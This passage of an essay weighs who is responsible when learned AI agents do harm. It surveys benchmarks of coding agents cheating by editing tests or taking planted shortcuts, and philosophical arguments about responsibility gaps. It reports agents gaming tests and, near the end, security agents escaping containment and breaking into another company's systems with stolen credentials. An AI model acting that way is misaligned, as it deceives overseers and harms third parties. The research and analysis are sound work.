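Strict wording reduced GPT-5's cheating by at least 84 points on single functions and by 12 points on repositories. Moving from single functions to repositories lowered cheating under the looser wording but raised it by 53 points under the strict wording. The comparison is rough, because the two sets contain different problems and Zhong and colleagues adapted the prompts between them, but it still shows that no single number describes the effect of either the wording or the environment on GPT-5.

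Zhong and colleagues also changed the agents' access to the tests in the repositories. Hiding the tests cut cheating to almost nothing, but the agents then solved fewer of the original problems. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored their performance on those problems, with a cheating rate between those for hidden tests and full access. Read-only access helped most with models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which usually cheated by changing the tests.

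The experiments varied wording and access separately, so nobody knows how agents with loose instructions and hidden tests would behave. Such agents would probably cheat very little, since it's hard to fit code to tests they can't see. If so, wording matters when agents can see the tests and hardly at all when they can't, much as the reward matters only when the rug is bare.

Another change gave agents a way to end the attempt and ask for a human when they found an error in the task. The strict wording already told them to stop in that situation, but the program normally kept them going for a fixed number of turns. With the new option, cheating fell from 54 to 9 per cent for GPT-5 and from 49 to 12 per cent for o3, though much less for Claude Opus 4.1. The results for GPT-5 fill three cells out of four:

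| GPT-5's cheating rate in repositories | No way to stop | Way to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Looser wording | 66% | Not measured |
| Strict wording | 54% | 9% |

The missing figure, x, is the cheating rate with the option to stop but without strict wording. Cheating falls by 57 points from the worst cell to the best. Adding the strict wording first lowers it by 12 points, and adding it second lowers it by x − 9, so the wording's Shapley share of the improvement is the average of the two, (3 + x)/2. If the option to stop is useless without strict wording, x is 66 and the wording's share is 34.5 points. If the two effects simply add, x is 21 and the share is 12. If wording has no effect once agents can stop, x is 9 and the share is 6. The share could therefore vary almost sixfold depending on x, which nobody has measured. The option also isn't purely a change to the environment, because an added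 instruction told agents when to use it.

*EvilGenie* (2025), another benchmark, raises the objection that not all of these passes are cheating, because many of them correct a test that was wrong. An agent that repairs a broken test and says so has not obviously deceived anyone. The objection is strongest under the looser wording, which doesn't tell the agent what to do about contradictory tests. Part of the fall from 85 per cent to 1 per cent may therefore reflect agents learning what the user wanted rather than becoming more honest.

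The benchmark itself also has faults. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reused the repository problems but dropped 54 of the 348 problems with a changed result and 66 of the 348 with a contradiction, because the alterations had broken the test files. Broken files are probably harder to pass, so the cheating rates for repository problems may be somewhat too low.

### Measurements on newer agents

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, tested every combination of wording and environment in their design. They gave seven agents machine-learning problems with a planted shortcut that raises the public score but fails on new data, and ran each kind of problem with and without a rule against such shortcuts. Averaged over all the problems, the rule reduced cheating only from 60.2 to 54.0 per cent. It lowered GPT-5.4's rate by 24.4 percentage points but raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's by 8.3.

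Cheating varied far more with the kind of shortcut than with the wording, from 82.5 and 72.5 per cent for two of the shortcuts to 16.3 per cent for the other. As Lewontin pointed out about genes and environments, a comparison like this holds only for the range of variation studied, so these figures don't show that the environment generally matters about ten times as much as the wording. A more forceful rule or a more uniform set of shortcuts could reverse the result. The lowest rate is also low partly because the judges excused some rule-breaking that didn't affect the final submission.

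Changing one sentence of a prompt can alter both what an agent does and whether that behaviour counts as cheating. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that consulting an existing proof is fine in an ordinary request but is cheating in an interview that calls for independent work. To isolate the change in behaviour, researchers would have to judge attempts under both prompts by the same standard.

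The benchmark avoids obviously impossible tasks and plants opportunities to cheat in ten kinds of work. Overall cheating rates ranged from 11.2 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7. Reminders such as "Don't cheat!" could reduce cheating substantially but did not reliably prevent it, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more often after a reminder to do its own work.

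Phan and colleagues also changed the *harness*, the program that connects a model to its tools, while keeping the tasks the same. Replacing Meta's own harness with a general one raised the average cheating rate of Muse Spark 1.3 from 41.6 to 96.6 per cent. The same switch barely changed the average for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which went from 51.7 to 49.2 per cent, although its rate changed greatly in some kinds of task, falling from 35 to 5 per cent in creative writing and rising from 25 to 57.5 per cent in board games. Prasad and colleagues found no significant effect when they switched harnesses for two older models.

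So the model is a third factor, and it interacts with the other two. METR (2026), which tests AI systems, likewise believes that cheating rates depend on the model's tendencies, the harness's prompts and the exact wording of the task. On matched tasks, Phan and colleagues found that the older GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came across fewer of the planted opportunities than newer models did, and took fewer of those they found. But a model's tendencies come partly from the tasks and environments its developer used in training, so some of the model's share of the outcome traces back to the people who made them.

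## The argument that no one is responsible for a learned agent's acts

Dividing an outcome among its causes concerns only *causal responsibility*, which means having made a difference to what happened. *Blameworthiness* means deserving moral criticism for it, and *liability* is a legal duty to answer for harm, usually by paying. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) uses the term *active responsibility* for a forward-looking duty to prevent or repair harm.

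One person may contribute to a harm while another deserves blame for it, owes compensation or has a duty to prevent a repeat. Suppose a box-pushing robot dirties a rug in a rented flat. The maker could have prevented this by training the robot with a penalty for dirtying rugs, and the resident could have prevented it by covering the rug, so both contributed to the outcome. But if the maker had good reason to think its robots would work only in warehouses, it may not deserve blame. The firm that installed the robot may owe the resident a new rug under its contract, although it did nothing wrong. Whoever can easily protect the next rug may now have a duty to do so.

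Philosophers usually set two conditions for blame. The person must have had control, meaning a real choice that affected the result, and must have known the relevant facts or been in a position to know them. For example, a driver whose brakes fail without warning lacks control, and a nurse who gives a patient the wrong drug from a mislabelled bottle lacks knowledge. Both cause harm, but neither deserves blame unless they ought to have checked.

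### Matthias's argument

Matthias (2004, *The responsibility gap*) argues that learning machines create harms for which no one meets the conditions for responsibility. With an ordinary machine, he says, the operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator because it tells the operator what the machine will do. The same applies to a candle, even without a written manual. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects candles to do that.

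With a learning machine, neither the manufacturer nor the operator is in this position. The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. People deserve blame for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and knew enough about it.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot predict or control what it comes to do.
3. The machine itself does not deserve blame.
4. So no one deserves blame when such a machine does harm.

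Most of the paper defends step 2. Someone who writes a program line by line can inspect and correct it. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large set of numbers that nobody can read directly, so its maker has to infer from tests what it will do. A reinforcement learning agent also learns by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable. If the agent keeps learning in use, its maker can't foresee all the people and situations that will shape it. As Matthias puts it, the programmer "transfers part of his control over the product to the environment".

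One of his examples is a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted that wait, because the system had changed its own settings since leaving the factory.

Many current agents don't learn in this way while people use them. Their developers stop training before release and can test the policy they release. That weakens step 2 but doesn't refute it, since tests cover only some of the situations an agent will meet. The CoinRun agent, for example, seemed to seek the coin until researchers moved the coin.

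### Control without prediction

The lift's makers can't predict its policy, but they choose its reward, and they can work out without seeing the policy whether that reward favours stranding the executive. Suppose the reward is minus the total waiting time. One possible policy makes the executive wait an extra 1,800 seconds but saves 2 seconds for each of 1,000 other passengers. The total falls by 200 seconds, so this reward favours stranding him. Suppose instead that the reward is minus the sum of the *squared* waiting times, and that everyone would otherwise have waited 30 seconds. The same policy then lowers the sum by about 116,000 for the other passengers but raises it by about 3.3 million for the executive, so stranding him reduces the reward.

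They also choose which actions are available. A fixed rule could send a lift to any call that is more than five minutes old, overriding the learned policy. Except during breakdowns or extreme traffic, this prevents the half-hour wait under every policy that training might produce, whereas a reward only influences which policy training produces. The building's owner chooses where to use the system, and a wait that is annoying in an office could be fatal in a hospital.

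Step 2 is therefore plausible if control means predicting each act, but often false if it means being able to make a harm more or less likely. Blame usually requires only the second kind of control. For example, people blame someone who fires a gun into a crowd even though the shooter can't predict whom the bullet will hit.

In a footnote, Matthias rejects statistical prediction because knowing how 97 per cent of lifts perform is no guarantee against errors. That is true, but people need figures like this one, not a guarantee, to judge whether a risk was reasonable. In another footnote, he accepts that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising their dangers, but calls this "a different point". It seems to be the main point, because selling the lift, choosing its reward and installing it are the human choices that led to the harm.

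Matthias's other examples also show more control than step 2 allows. One is a program that diagnoses lung cancer where no specialist is available. Its makers ensured that it would rarely miss a cancer, though this meant more false alarms. They controlled which kind of error would be more common, and Matthias thinks they chose correctly. A patient who suffers from a false alarm may have nobody to blame, but that would be because nobody did anything wrong, not because the makers lacked control.

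In another example, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery, and then runs into a small child. The maker decided what the robot should optimise and left it able to gallop, and the parents let it run around the flat with the child there. Any of these choices might have been careless, even though nobody could have predicted the collision.

The argument is stronger when it relies on lack of knowledge. The CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal even though its reward was right. A developer whose agent did this before anyone had described the problem would have a good excuse, but that excuse is much weaker now that Langosco and colleagues have published both the failure and a partial remedy. Such knowledge closes some gaps in responsibility over time, though new kinds of failure can always appear.

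### Whether the agent itself could be blamed

Matthias doesn't argue for step 3, since he is concerned with the human side. Keshet (2026) defends it for language models in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*. Keshet argues that a morally responsible agent must be able to commit itself to an action and recognise the action as its own, which it can do only if its thoughts mean something to it. Keshet thinks a model's output is like a thermometer's reading, which is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. The model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text and typically draws one at random according to those probabilities, which Keshet argues is not making a choice.

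Keshet says that models learn from human text and that sampling plays no part in training, but in reinforcement learning a model learns from attempts it has sampled itself. This doesn't show that models can commit themselves to anything, but it does mean that an account of next-word prediction isn't enough to settle whether they can. Keshet also concludes that responsibility remains with designers, deployers, users and institutions. Even if the machine isn't responsible, this doesn't follow, because Matthias claims that the people may not be responsible either.

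In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue that society could hold some agents answerable without deciding whether they are conscious. They compare this with maritime law, under which a court can seize a ship and sell it to pay for damage when the owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. An agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers might keep running for years after its owner dies. If it then caused harm, a court could similarly seize its funds or stop its software.

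This is a good argument for having some way to sanction an agent when no human is within reach. But such a sanction is closer to liability than to blame, since nobody thinks the ship deserved to be sold. Leibo and colleagues would resist this contrast, because they see both moral and legal personhood as statuses that communities confer for practical reasons. A practical worry is that a company could avoid compensating the people it harms by having an agent with very little money held liable instead.

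### Denying, accepting, dividing or filling the gap

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a book chapter, argues both that autonomous systems need not create a responsibility gap and that a gap need not be a problem. One way to deny the gap is to reply that people control the reward, the actions and the place of use. The main weakness of this reply is that it may leave people with too little blame. If a small oversight in a reward leads to a death, the engineer may deserve only mild criticism, but the death may still seem to call for more. Ordinary carelessness raises the same difficulty, so the problem isn't specific to learning machines.

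Others accept that responsibility gaps exist but think society can tolerate them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a version of this view by Simpson and Müller (2016), who point out that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable, and that we accept this if everyone took reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller think the same can hold for AI, provided that the technology reduces the overall risk, minimises the risk to each person, and fails as rarely as is technically feasible.

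Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some responsibility gaps are acceptable, but object that this argument comes close to begging the question, because what counts as reasonable care for AI is the point in dispute. Phan and colleagues' results support their objection, since changing only the harness more than doubled one model's cheating rate. A failure rate measured in one set-up may therefore not predict the rate in another well, which makes it hard to set a tolerance like those engineers set for bridges.

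Santoni de Sio and Mecacci themselves divide the gap into four:

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame | An avoidable road crash that no individual could predict or prevent |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their own decisions | A doctor who can't explain an AI-assisted diagnosis to a patient |
| Public accountability | Officials' ability to explain themselves to the public | A government that relies on a private company's system |
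| Active responsibility | Awareness of a duty to prevent harm, or the ability or will to fulfil it | Managers who consider only the technical benefits of AI |

Matthias's argument concerns only culpability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that bureaucracies and companies can create gaps in culpability without any learning machines. They say these gaps matter because people who can expect to avoid blame have less reason to be careful, victims are less likely to receive compensation, and public anger may settle on a scapegoat.

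The division is useful because solving one problem may leave another unsolved. A hospital might compensate a patient for a wrong diagnosis and still be unable to explain it. But the last row of the table doesn't describe a case in which no one is responsible, since a manager who neglects a duty to prevent harm can be blamed in the ordinary way. And naming the other gaps doesn't help to decide whether Matthias is right about culpability.

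Another way to fill the gap is to have someone answer for the agent without being at fault. This is *vicarious* responsibility, and Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, cite Goetze's idea of "moral entanglement" as an example. A parent can apologise and pay for a window their child broke without admitting to breaking it. Developers might owe the same to people their agents harm. Someone could also accept responsibility in advance, as Matthias thinks the operator of an ordinary machine does by switching it on.

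Both proposals give the victim someone to turn to, but neither makes that person blameworthy. If a firm could not have known about a danger, promising to take the blame doesn't change what it knew. The promise is better understood as accepting liability and a duty to repair the harm. A firm might also give the role to a junior employee with no real control over the agent.

### When a decision procedure leaves no one responsible

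Some recent work treats the responsibility gap as a mathematical problem. Under Jiang and Naumov's test, there is a gap when no single person could have guaranteed a better result. Letting people act in order, with knowledge of the earlier choices, sometimes closes a gap, because whoever acts later may be able to guarantee a good result. Jiang and Naumov also prove that, for a procedure written as a logical formula, checking for gaps is very hard in general, because it requires finding out, for every bad outcome, whether somebody had an action that would have prevented it whatever choices came later.

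In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) ask who is responsible for the gap itself. Suppose nobody reviews a paper submitted to a conference. If the chair assigned it to a reviewer, that reviewer is responsible. If the chair never assigned it, no reviewer is responsible, but the chair is responsible for that gap. They call the chair's responsibility *second-order*.

The same idea applies to the blocked-route case. If the maker first left dirt out of the reward and the owner then left a way round the rug, nobody was responsible by the basic test. Had the maker included a penalty for dirt, the owner could have guaranteed a clean rug by leaving the way open, and so would have been responsible for any dirt. The maker therefore has second-order responsibility.

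Jiang and Naumov prove that if n parties each act once, in order, and at least one combination of their choices avoids the harm, then someone is always responsible at some level no higher than n. But the responsible party can be a machine. If the robot counts as the last party and could always have gone round the rug, the robot is responsible, which doesn't answer Matthias. The test also covers only control, not whether the maker could have known that its omission would matter.

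Tibebu and Shemtaga claim to prove that some groups of people and AI agents must leave a gap. Their theorem concerns groups in which influence runs in a loop. In one of their examples, a diagnostic program informs a treatment program, a physician reviews the recommendation, and the physician's updates go back to the diagnostic program. They set four conditions for dividing up responsibility for an outcome:

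- Nobody has a share without having a causal effect on the outcome.
- Nobody's share is greater than the probability they could have given to the outcome, knowing what they did.
- At least one share is above some minimum.
- The shares add up to 1.

They measure an AI agent's autonomy by multiplying two fractions: how much of its behaviour falls outside what its supervisor would approve, and how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. For the treatment program these are 0.25 and 0.70, which gives 0.175. Let Λ be the lowest such value in the loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that nobody in the loop can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ. In a loop of k members, the shares then add up to at most k(1 − Λ), which is less than 1 whenever

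Λ > 1 − 1/k

This threshold is called the "Accountability Horizon". For a loop of three it is about 0.667, so the hospital is well below it. In a hypothetical trading system with a Λ of 0.7, the three shares can add up to at most 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, which leaves a tenth of the responsibility assigned to nobody.

The theorem rests on three assumptions. The first is that each AI agent's policy is a mixture of a human-aligned part and an autonomous part. The second is that anyone who has an effect on an outcome has some ability to foresee it, and anyone who can foresee it has some effect on it. The third is that the feedback in the loop settles into a single stable state. Tibebu and Shemtaga simulated 3,000 artificial groups, but they acknowledge that the simulations check only that the model is consistent, not that it describes real systems.

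A more serious problem is with the claim that nobody can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ. The proof limits how much information people have about the outcome, not how probable they can think it is. If something happens 95 per cent of the time, anyone who knows this can give it a probability of 0.95, even when Λ is 0.7. An appendix includes a term for this base rate, but the main result omits it, so the proof fails for common outcomes.

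The limit on shares is implausible when outcomes are rare. Suppose a drunk driver has a one in a hundred chance of crashing, and crashes. Under the limit, the driver could bear at most 1 per cent of the responsibility. The limit thus creates a responsibility gap in an ordinary case of recklessness that involves no AI, so it can't show that AI agents create the gaps in other cases.

In the model, it is also the case that only members of the loop can bear responsibility for an outcome. These include the AI agents but not a developer who chose their rewards or built their training environments, because the model takes the agents' policies as given. If the model included those earlier choices, the developer would have a causal effect on the outcome, and the developer's blame would depend on what they knew, or should have known, when they made them.

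## Whether setting a task and building an environment carry different blame

People disagree about whether setting a task carries more blame than building an environment. Many feel that it does, because telling an agent what to achieve seems closer to ordering the harm than leaving a rug on the floor does. Others would blame whoever arranged the room. A third group thinks the kind of choice is irrelevant, which may be right if blame depends on what people knew when they chose.

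### Blame follows the goal

The *goal view* takes people who give orders as its model:

1. Whoever directs an agent to an end answers for the means that it will predictably take to that end.
2. A task-setter directs the agent to an end, and an environment-builder does not.
3. So if the agent does harm as a predictable means to its task, the task-setter deserves blame that the environment-builder doesn't.

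Under Premise 1, people can't escape blame by giving vague orders. Someone who sets a bare goal to avoid naming the means is no less to blame than someone who names them. A gang leader who tells a violent subordinate to "get the money back" can't excuse himself by saying he never mentioned violence. People may be tempted to give machines vague orders for the same reason. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had people instruct machine agents to do tasks in which cheating was profitable. People requested cheating more often when they could do so without telling the machine precisely what to do.

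Giving orders also weakens people's sense of having brought about the outcome, even when the outcome is harmless, according to *Only giving orders?* (2018). The paper also describes a variant of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in which obedience rose from 65 to 92.5 per cent when participants watched somebody else carry out the punishment they had decided on. So a task-setter who feels remote from a harm may still be fully to blame for it.

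The problem with the goal view is the word "predictably", because which means are predictable depends on the environment. The maker that penalizes its robot 1 per step can't predict a dirty rug unless it expects its robots to meet rugs. A defender can reasonably reply that task-setters answer only for means they foresaw or should have foreseen, but an environment-builder may foresee the same means. Suppose an owner wants the insurance money for her rug, learns that the robot always takes the shortest route, and lays the rug across it. She hasn't changed the task, yet she is more to blame than the maker that forgot about rugs.

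### Blame follows control over the circumstances

The *circumstances view* starts from the moment when the agent acts:

1. Once training has ended, what an agent does depends on the circumstances it meets.
2. Whoever controls those circumstances can make the harmful act impossible, whereas a task-setter can only make the agent less inclined to do it.
3. Someone who could have made a harm impossible, and didn't, deserves more blame than someone who could only have made it less likely.
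4. So the environment-builder deserves more blame than the task-setter.

Premise 2 has some experimental support. In Zhong and colleagues' repository problems, hiding the tests reduced cheating far more than strict instructions did.

But two owners can have the same power over a room without being equally to blame for damage in it. Suppose they have identical robots and identical rugs. One has watched the robot cross a neighbour's rug and has a protective sheet in the cupboard. The other has never seen the robot move, and its manual doesn't mention rugs. Both leave the rug bare, and the robot does damage of 5 in each home. Only the owner who knew the risk to the rug is to blame.

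A defender can say that control requires information. The owner who didn't know could physically have covered the rug but had no reason to, so she didn't control the outcome in the relevant sense. This gives the right answer about the two owners, but only by making knowledge part of control. Knowledge separates task-setters in the same way, since a maker that has received many complaints about rugs is more to blame than one that has received none.

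### Blame follows foresight, ability and cost

That leads to the *foresight view*:

1. How much blame a person deserves for a harm depends only on whether they could foresee it, whether they could prevent it, and what prevention would have cost.
2. A task-setter and an environment-builder can be in the same position on all three counts.
3. So whether someone set the task or built the environment makes no difference in itself.

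The view leads to definite advice when the numbers are known. A sheet for the rug costs 0.4 and the dirt costs 5. If the owner thinks the robot will cross the rug with probability p, the sheet is worth laying for a single delivery when 5p is greater than 0.4. This holds for any p above 0.08, so even a slight suspicion should be enough.

The maker's calculation is different because the maker sells many robots. Suppose it sells 10,000, and 1,000 of them go to homes with a rug in the way. On each delivery, avoiding the rug saves 5 in dirt and takes 2 extra steps, a net gain of 3. One delivery in each of those homes gains 3,000, enough to justify retraining that costs 2,500. For a single custom-built robot, it would take 834 deliveries to recover that cost. Makers may therefore often have to do more than owners, but the reason is the number of homes one correction reaches. A company that supplied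 identical floors to all those homes would be in the same position.

Gilbert and colleagues describe a case in which blame depends on who knew what. A fleet of self-driving cars learns to exploit the traffic signals in a residential neighbourhood, disrupting other road users. They ask whether the fault lies with designers who failed to document the behaviour, city planners who admitted the fleet despite documented risks, or fleet managers who hid the documents. They propose a public "Reward Report" that records the designs a company considered and why it rejected them. Such a record would make some harms easier to foresee, so the people responsible would have fewer excuses.

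As stated, though, premise 1 leaves out obligation and intention, which also affect blame. A dinner guest may know everything the owner knows about the robot and could lay the sheet just as easily, but looking after the rug isn't the guest's job. And an owner who lays a rug across the robot's route to collect the insurance money deserves more blame than a lazy owner who is equally certain the robot will dirty it.

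The best reply is to add both to the list. The conclusion still holds because neither belongs to only one kind of choice. The fraud was a change to the environment, and covering the rug would have been one too. In practice, setting a task may still make a difference, because someone who sends an agent to do their work usually takes on a duty to monitor it, unlike the person who laid the floor.

### Layers of intention

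*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) defends something close to the goal view for everyone involved in building and using AI. It appeared in PNAS as a Perspective, a format for arguing a position, and Hilbert discloses having given expert testimony in lawsuits over social media algorithms and AI.

The argument starts from how machine learning differs from ordinary programming. A programmer writes a procedure. In machine learning, people supply data and a goal, and training finds the procedure. No learning can begin until somebody has chosen an *objective function*, the formula that training tries to maximise or minimise. Reward functions are one kind. Hilbert then adds four further layers of deliberate human choice:

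| Layer | Who acts | What they choose | Comparison with raising a child |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective function | Investors and the developer | What training optimises | Parents' choice of language and values |
| 1. Training and alignment | The developer | Data, network design and feedback | Upbringing and schooling |
| 2. Deployment | The provider or deployer | Audience, system prompt and safeguards | The rules of a school or club |
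| 3. User interaction | The user | Prompts and instructions | Directions from a teacher or coach |
| 4. Duty of care | The user or operator | Whether to watch for failures and correct them | Stepping in when the child shows signs of trouble |

These layers follow the order in which people make and use a system, so they don't match the division between task and environment. People mostly set tasks at layers 0 and 3, but layer 2 can involve both, since a system prompt can contain a task and the choice of audience is part of the environment.

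On Hilbert's account, the layers differ in how specifically each person intended the harmful output. A manufacturer that makes a one-sided die knows which face will land up, so it intends that result. A manufacturer of fair dice chooses the odds but not any particular roll. If a roll does harm, the manufacturer may be reckless or negligent, depending on what it could foresee. A language model is like a die with an enormous number of sides. Its developer shaped the odds through data and training but did not choose the words that any user would see.

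Hilbert grades culpability by the levels used in American criminal law, from purpose down through knowledge and recklessness to negligence. Designers who build randomness into a product are still responsible for it, but how much blame they carry depends on the odds of rare results and on what they knew or should have known about them. A warning can shift some responsibility to the user. For example, if harm follows whenever a fair die shows the same number five times in a row, Hilbert suggests that a clear warning might be enough.

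That example, however, shows a weakness in grading by specificity, because selling more dice makes harm more certain without making anyone's intention more specific. Hilbert puts the chance of harm at 0.01 per cent, which is about right for rolling one chosen number five times in a row ((1/6)⁵, or 0.013 per cent). But the harm is supposed to follow whichever number repeats, so the chance is (1/6)⁴, or 0.077 per cent. If a million people each roll five times, about 770 of them will come to harm. The manufacturer intends no particular roll, but it can be practically certain that hundreds of people will suffer, which looks like knowledge on the ladder.

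OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of its weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania, which for 900 million users would be 630,000 people a week. The estimate counts everyone who shows these signs, whether or not ChatGPT contributed. But a company with this estimate knows that it serves a very large number of vulnerable people, and Hilbert rightly treats that scale as relevant to what the company owes them.

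### Whether the chain of intention ever breaks

Hilbert claims that the chain of human intention from objective to output can weaken but never breaks in current systems. It would break only if a system replaced its own objective with one that no human input had shaped. When one model scores another, a person still chose that training method. In Hilbert's view, reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation don't break the chain either, because they result from the interaction between human intentions and training environments.

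Everything a trained model does is caused in part by deliberate choices. The same is true of every bridge and kitchen knife, so tracing a harm back to those choices isn't enough to determine who is to blame for it.

Hilbert also makes a stronger claim, that every goal in the process is "set and sustained by somebody's intention". The CoinRun agent, which ran to the end of the level instead of seeking the coin, is a counterexample. It never rewrote its reward function. Its designers' choice of levels caused it to pursue the wrong goal, but nobody intended that goal in Hilbert's sense of choosing or endorsing it.

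Hilbert also cites the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that people intend the means they take to their chosen ends. On her view, a general who bombs a city to end a war can't escape blame by claiming he intended only the peace. Her view doesn't obviously apply to a developer, because the agent selects the means and the developer may never have thought of them.

Hilbert's own example from July 2026 is a good test. OpenAI ran cybersecurity agents with safety classifiers switched off to measure what they could do, and gave them only the goal of scoring well on a security benchmark. The agents escaped their containment and used stolen credentials to break into another company's systems over four and a half days, leaving records of about 17,600 actions. The people in charge didn't intend the break-in, even though it served the goal they had set. The case for blaming them is that anyone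 who removes the safeguards from agents skilled at hacking should expect some of them to try hacking real systems.

That is an argument about foresight, and Hilbert partly accepts it. The article says that liability requires only that deliberate decisions made a *category* of output a foreseeable risk. It adds that unexpected behaviour in the service of a human goal increases responsibility for setting the goal. This seems right if the people who set the goal had reason to expect the behaviour. Hilbert cites Nick Bostrom's idea that some sub-goals, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown, are useful for almost any goal, and a developer who knows this has a general warning. If they had no reason to expect the behaviour, its strangeness is an excuse. Tracing intentions is a good way to identify whose foresight to examine, but it doesn't show how much they foresaw.

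A remote objective may not explain a particular harm, such as a chatbot drawing a lonely teenager into an intimate attachment. Most large language models begin by learning to predict the next word of human text, which Hilbert counts as a human goal like any other. Hilbert cites safety scores for emotional grooming and manipulation that range from 0 per cent for Grok 4 to 90 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Among OpenAI's models, the score rose from 8 per cent for GPT-4o to 90 per cent for GPT-5.2, then fell to 77 per cent for GPT-5.4. If all these models started from next-word prediction, that objective can't account for the differences between them. The differences must come from later choices about data, feedback and safeguards, and Hilbert also concludes from the scores that the failures are commercial choices, not technical necessities.

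Next-word prediction may explain other faults better. A model trained to produce likely text can be expected to produce some likely-sounding falsehoods. For any layer, it helps to ask whether a realistic different choice there would have prevented the behaviour. A different choice at either layer 1 or layer 2 would probably have prevented the chatbot's behaviour, but one at layer 0 probably would not.

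### Dogs, children and dishwashers

Hilbert argues that we already know how to assign responsibility through a long chain of intention, because we do it when a child or a domestic animal causes harm. The comparison supports the conclusion better than it supports the principle that responsibility follows intention. When a dog bites for its own reasons, the bite doesn't come from its keeper's intention, but the keeper still deserves blame if the dog has bitten before and he leaves the gate open. If he trained it to attack strangers, he set the task as well. But a keeper who leaves the gate open knowing that a previous owner trained the dog to attack seems hardly less to blame than one who trained it himself.

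The law often makes the keeper of a wild animal pay for the harm it does, however careful he was, and Hilbert mentions this as the extreme case. The keeper can be liable without being to blame. If an earthquake breaks a well-built tiger cage, he may owe compensation, but few people would think him a bad keeper.

Parents are a closer comparison in one respect, because they shape what a child wants as well as where the child goes. Hilbert says parents should know whether their child needs glasses before the child cycles to school. But as children grow up, they become responsible for their own actions, and their parents' share of the blame shrinks. There is no agreed point at which this happens for a learned agent, so a developer can't expect to be released from responsibility just because its agent has become more capable.

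Gilbert and colleagues suggest that a designer training an agent to wash dishes should ask whether the work is more like designing a dishwasher or teaching a child to wash up. A dishwasher is built to meet a stand-in for "clean dish" and doesn't understand what a dish is or what happens to it afterwards. Installing one also changes how people use the sink, towels and counter. A child learns from steady feedback in a kitchen that stays as it was. The dishwasher's designer can reorganise the activity, while the teacher only passes on how people already do it.

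The dishwasher's designer and the teacher deserve blame for different things. If the dishwasher ruins a wooden bowl that people used to wash by hand, the designer can't blame the kitchen's old habits, because he replaced them. If the child cuts herself on a knife that somebody left in the sink, the teacher may share the blame with that person if the teacher should have looked. The difference lies in how much of an activity each has taken over, not in whether they set a task or built an environment, since the dishwasher's designer does both. Someone who replaces a whole practice has a duty to find out what the old practice protected, including things that nobody had written down.

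### Entrapment and engineered people

A police officer who leaves an unlocked bicycle in the street and waits for a thief has changed the thief's environment, while one who spends weeks persuading a reluctant man to steal a bicycle has given him a goal. Most people would think worse of the second officer and more readily excuse the man he persuaded. This seems to support the view that setting a goal carries more blame than shaping an environment.

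But circumstances can influence a person as strongly as words can. Suppose an officer gets a man sacked, makes sure that nobody else hires him, and then leaves a bicycle outside his door every morning. The officer never suggests a theft, but seems as much to blame as one who talks someone into stealing, because both set out to make a thief of somebody who wasn't one. Leaving a single bicycle in the street does much less to change what a person would otherwise have done, and that explains the difference in blame better than the distinction between goals and circumstances does.

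The officer with the single bicycle can also say that whoever took it was already inclined to steal. A developer that leaves its own agent an easy way to cheat usually can't say this, because its training helped produce the inclination.

Philosophers have imagined more complete forms of control. Derk Pereboom gives four versions of a story in which a man called Plum kills someone for selfish reasons. In the first, neuroscientists steer Plum's reasoning from moment to moment. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly. In the third, his family and community trained him to reason that way. In the fourth, he is an ordinary person in a world where earlier causes determine everything. Pereboom argues that Plum isn't responsible in the first version and that no change from one version to the next makes a relevant difference, so ordinary people in such a world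 wouldn't be responsible either. Some critics argue in the opposite direction, that ordinary people would be responsible and so a manipulated Plum would be too.

In a story by Alfred Mele, a goddess called Diana knows the laws of nature and the complete state of the universe. She assembles a fertilised egg so that the resulting man, Ernie, will perform a particular act thirty years later.

Both stories are about whether the engineered person is responsible, but the engineers are more relevant here. Diana never gives Ernie a task. She arranges some matter and lets events run, but if the resulting act is a murder, she has planned a murder. If the neuroscientists program Plum's motives so that he will kill, they have planned one too. When engineers fully foresee and intend the outcome, it makes no difference to their blame whether they worked on the agent's aims or on its starting conditions.

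Plum's family and community, by contrast, shaped his aims for years but may have had no idea that he would kill. If so, they deserve little blame for the killing. An AI developer is usually more like them than like Diana, with the large difference that it can run its agent through thousands of trials before releasing it and can be blamed if it doesn't. The developer's blame wouldn't shrink if agents themselves could be blamed, since two people who plan a murder together can each be fully to blame for it.

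### How people assign blame in experiments

Experiments can't settle who deserves blame, but they show which considerations affect people's judgments. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave each of about 160 people in Britain and America one of three stories in which an AI system hacks into bank accounts. Participants rated the user and the AI separately, from 0 to 100.

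| Who chose what | Blame: user | Blame: AI | Foresight: user | Foresight: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the hacking | 86.7 | 47.4 | 81.0 | 51.9 |
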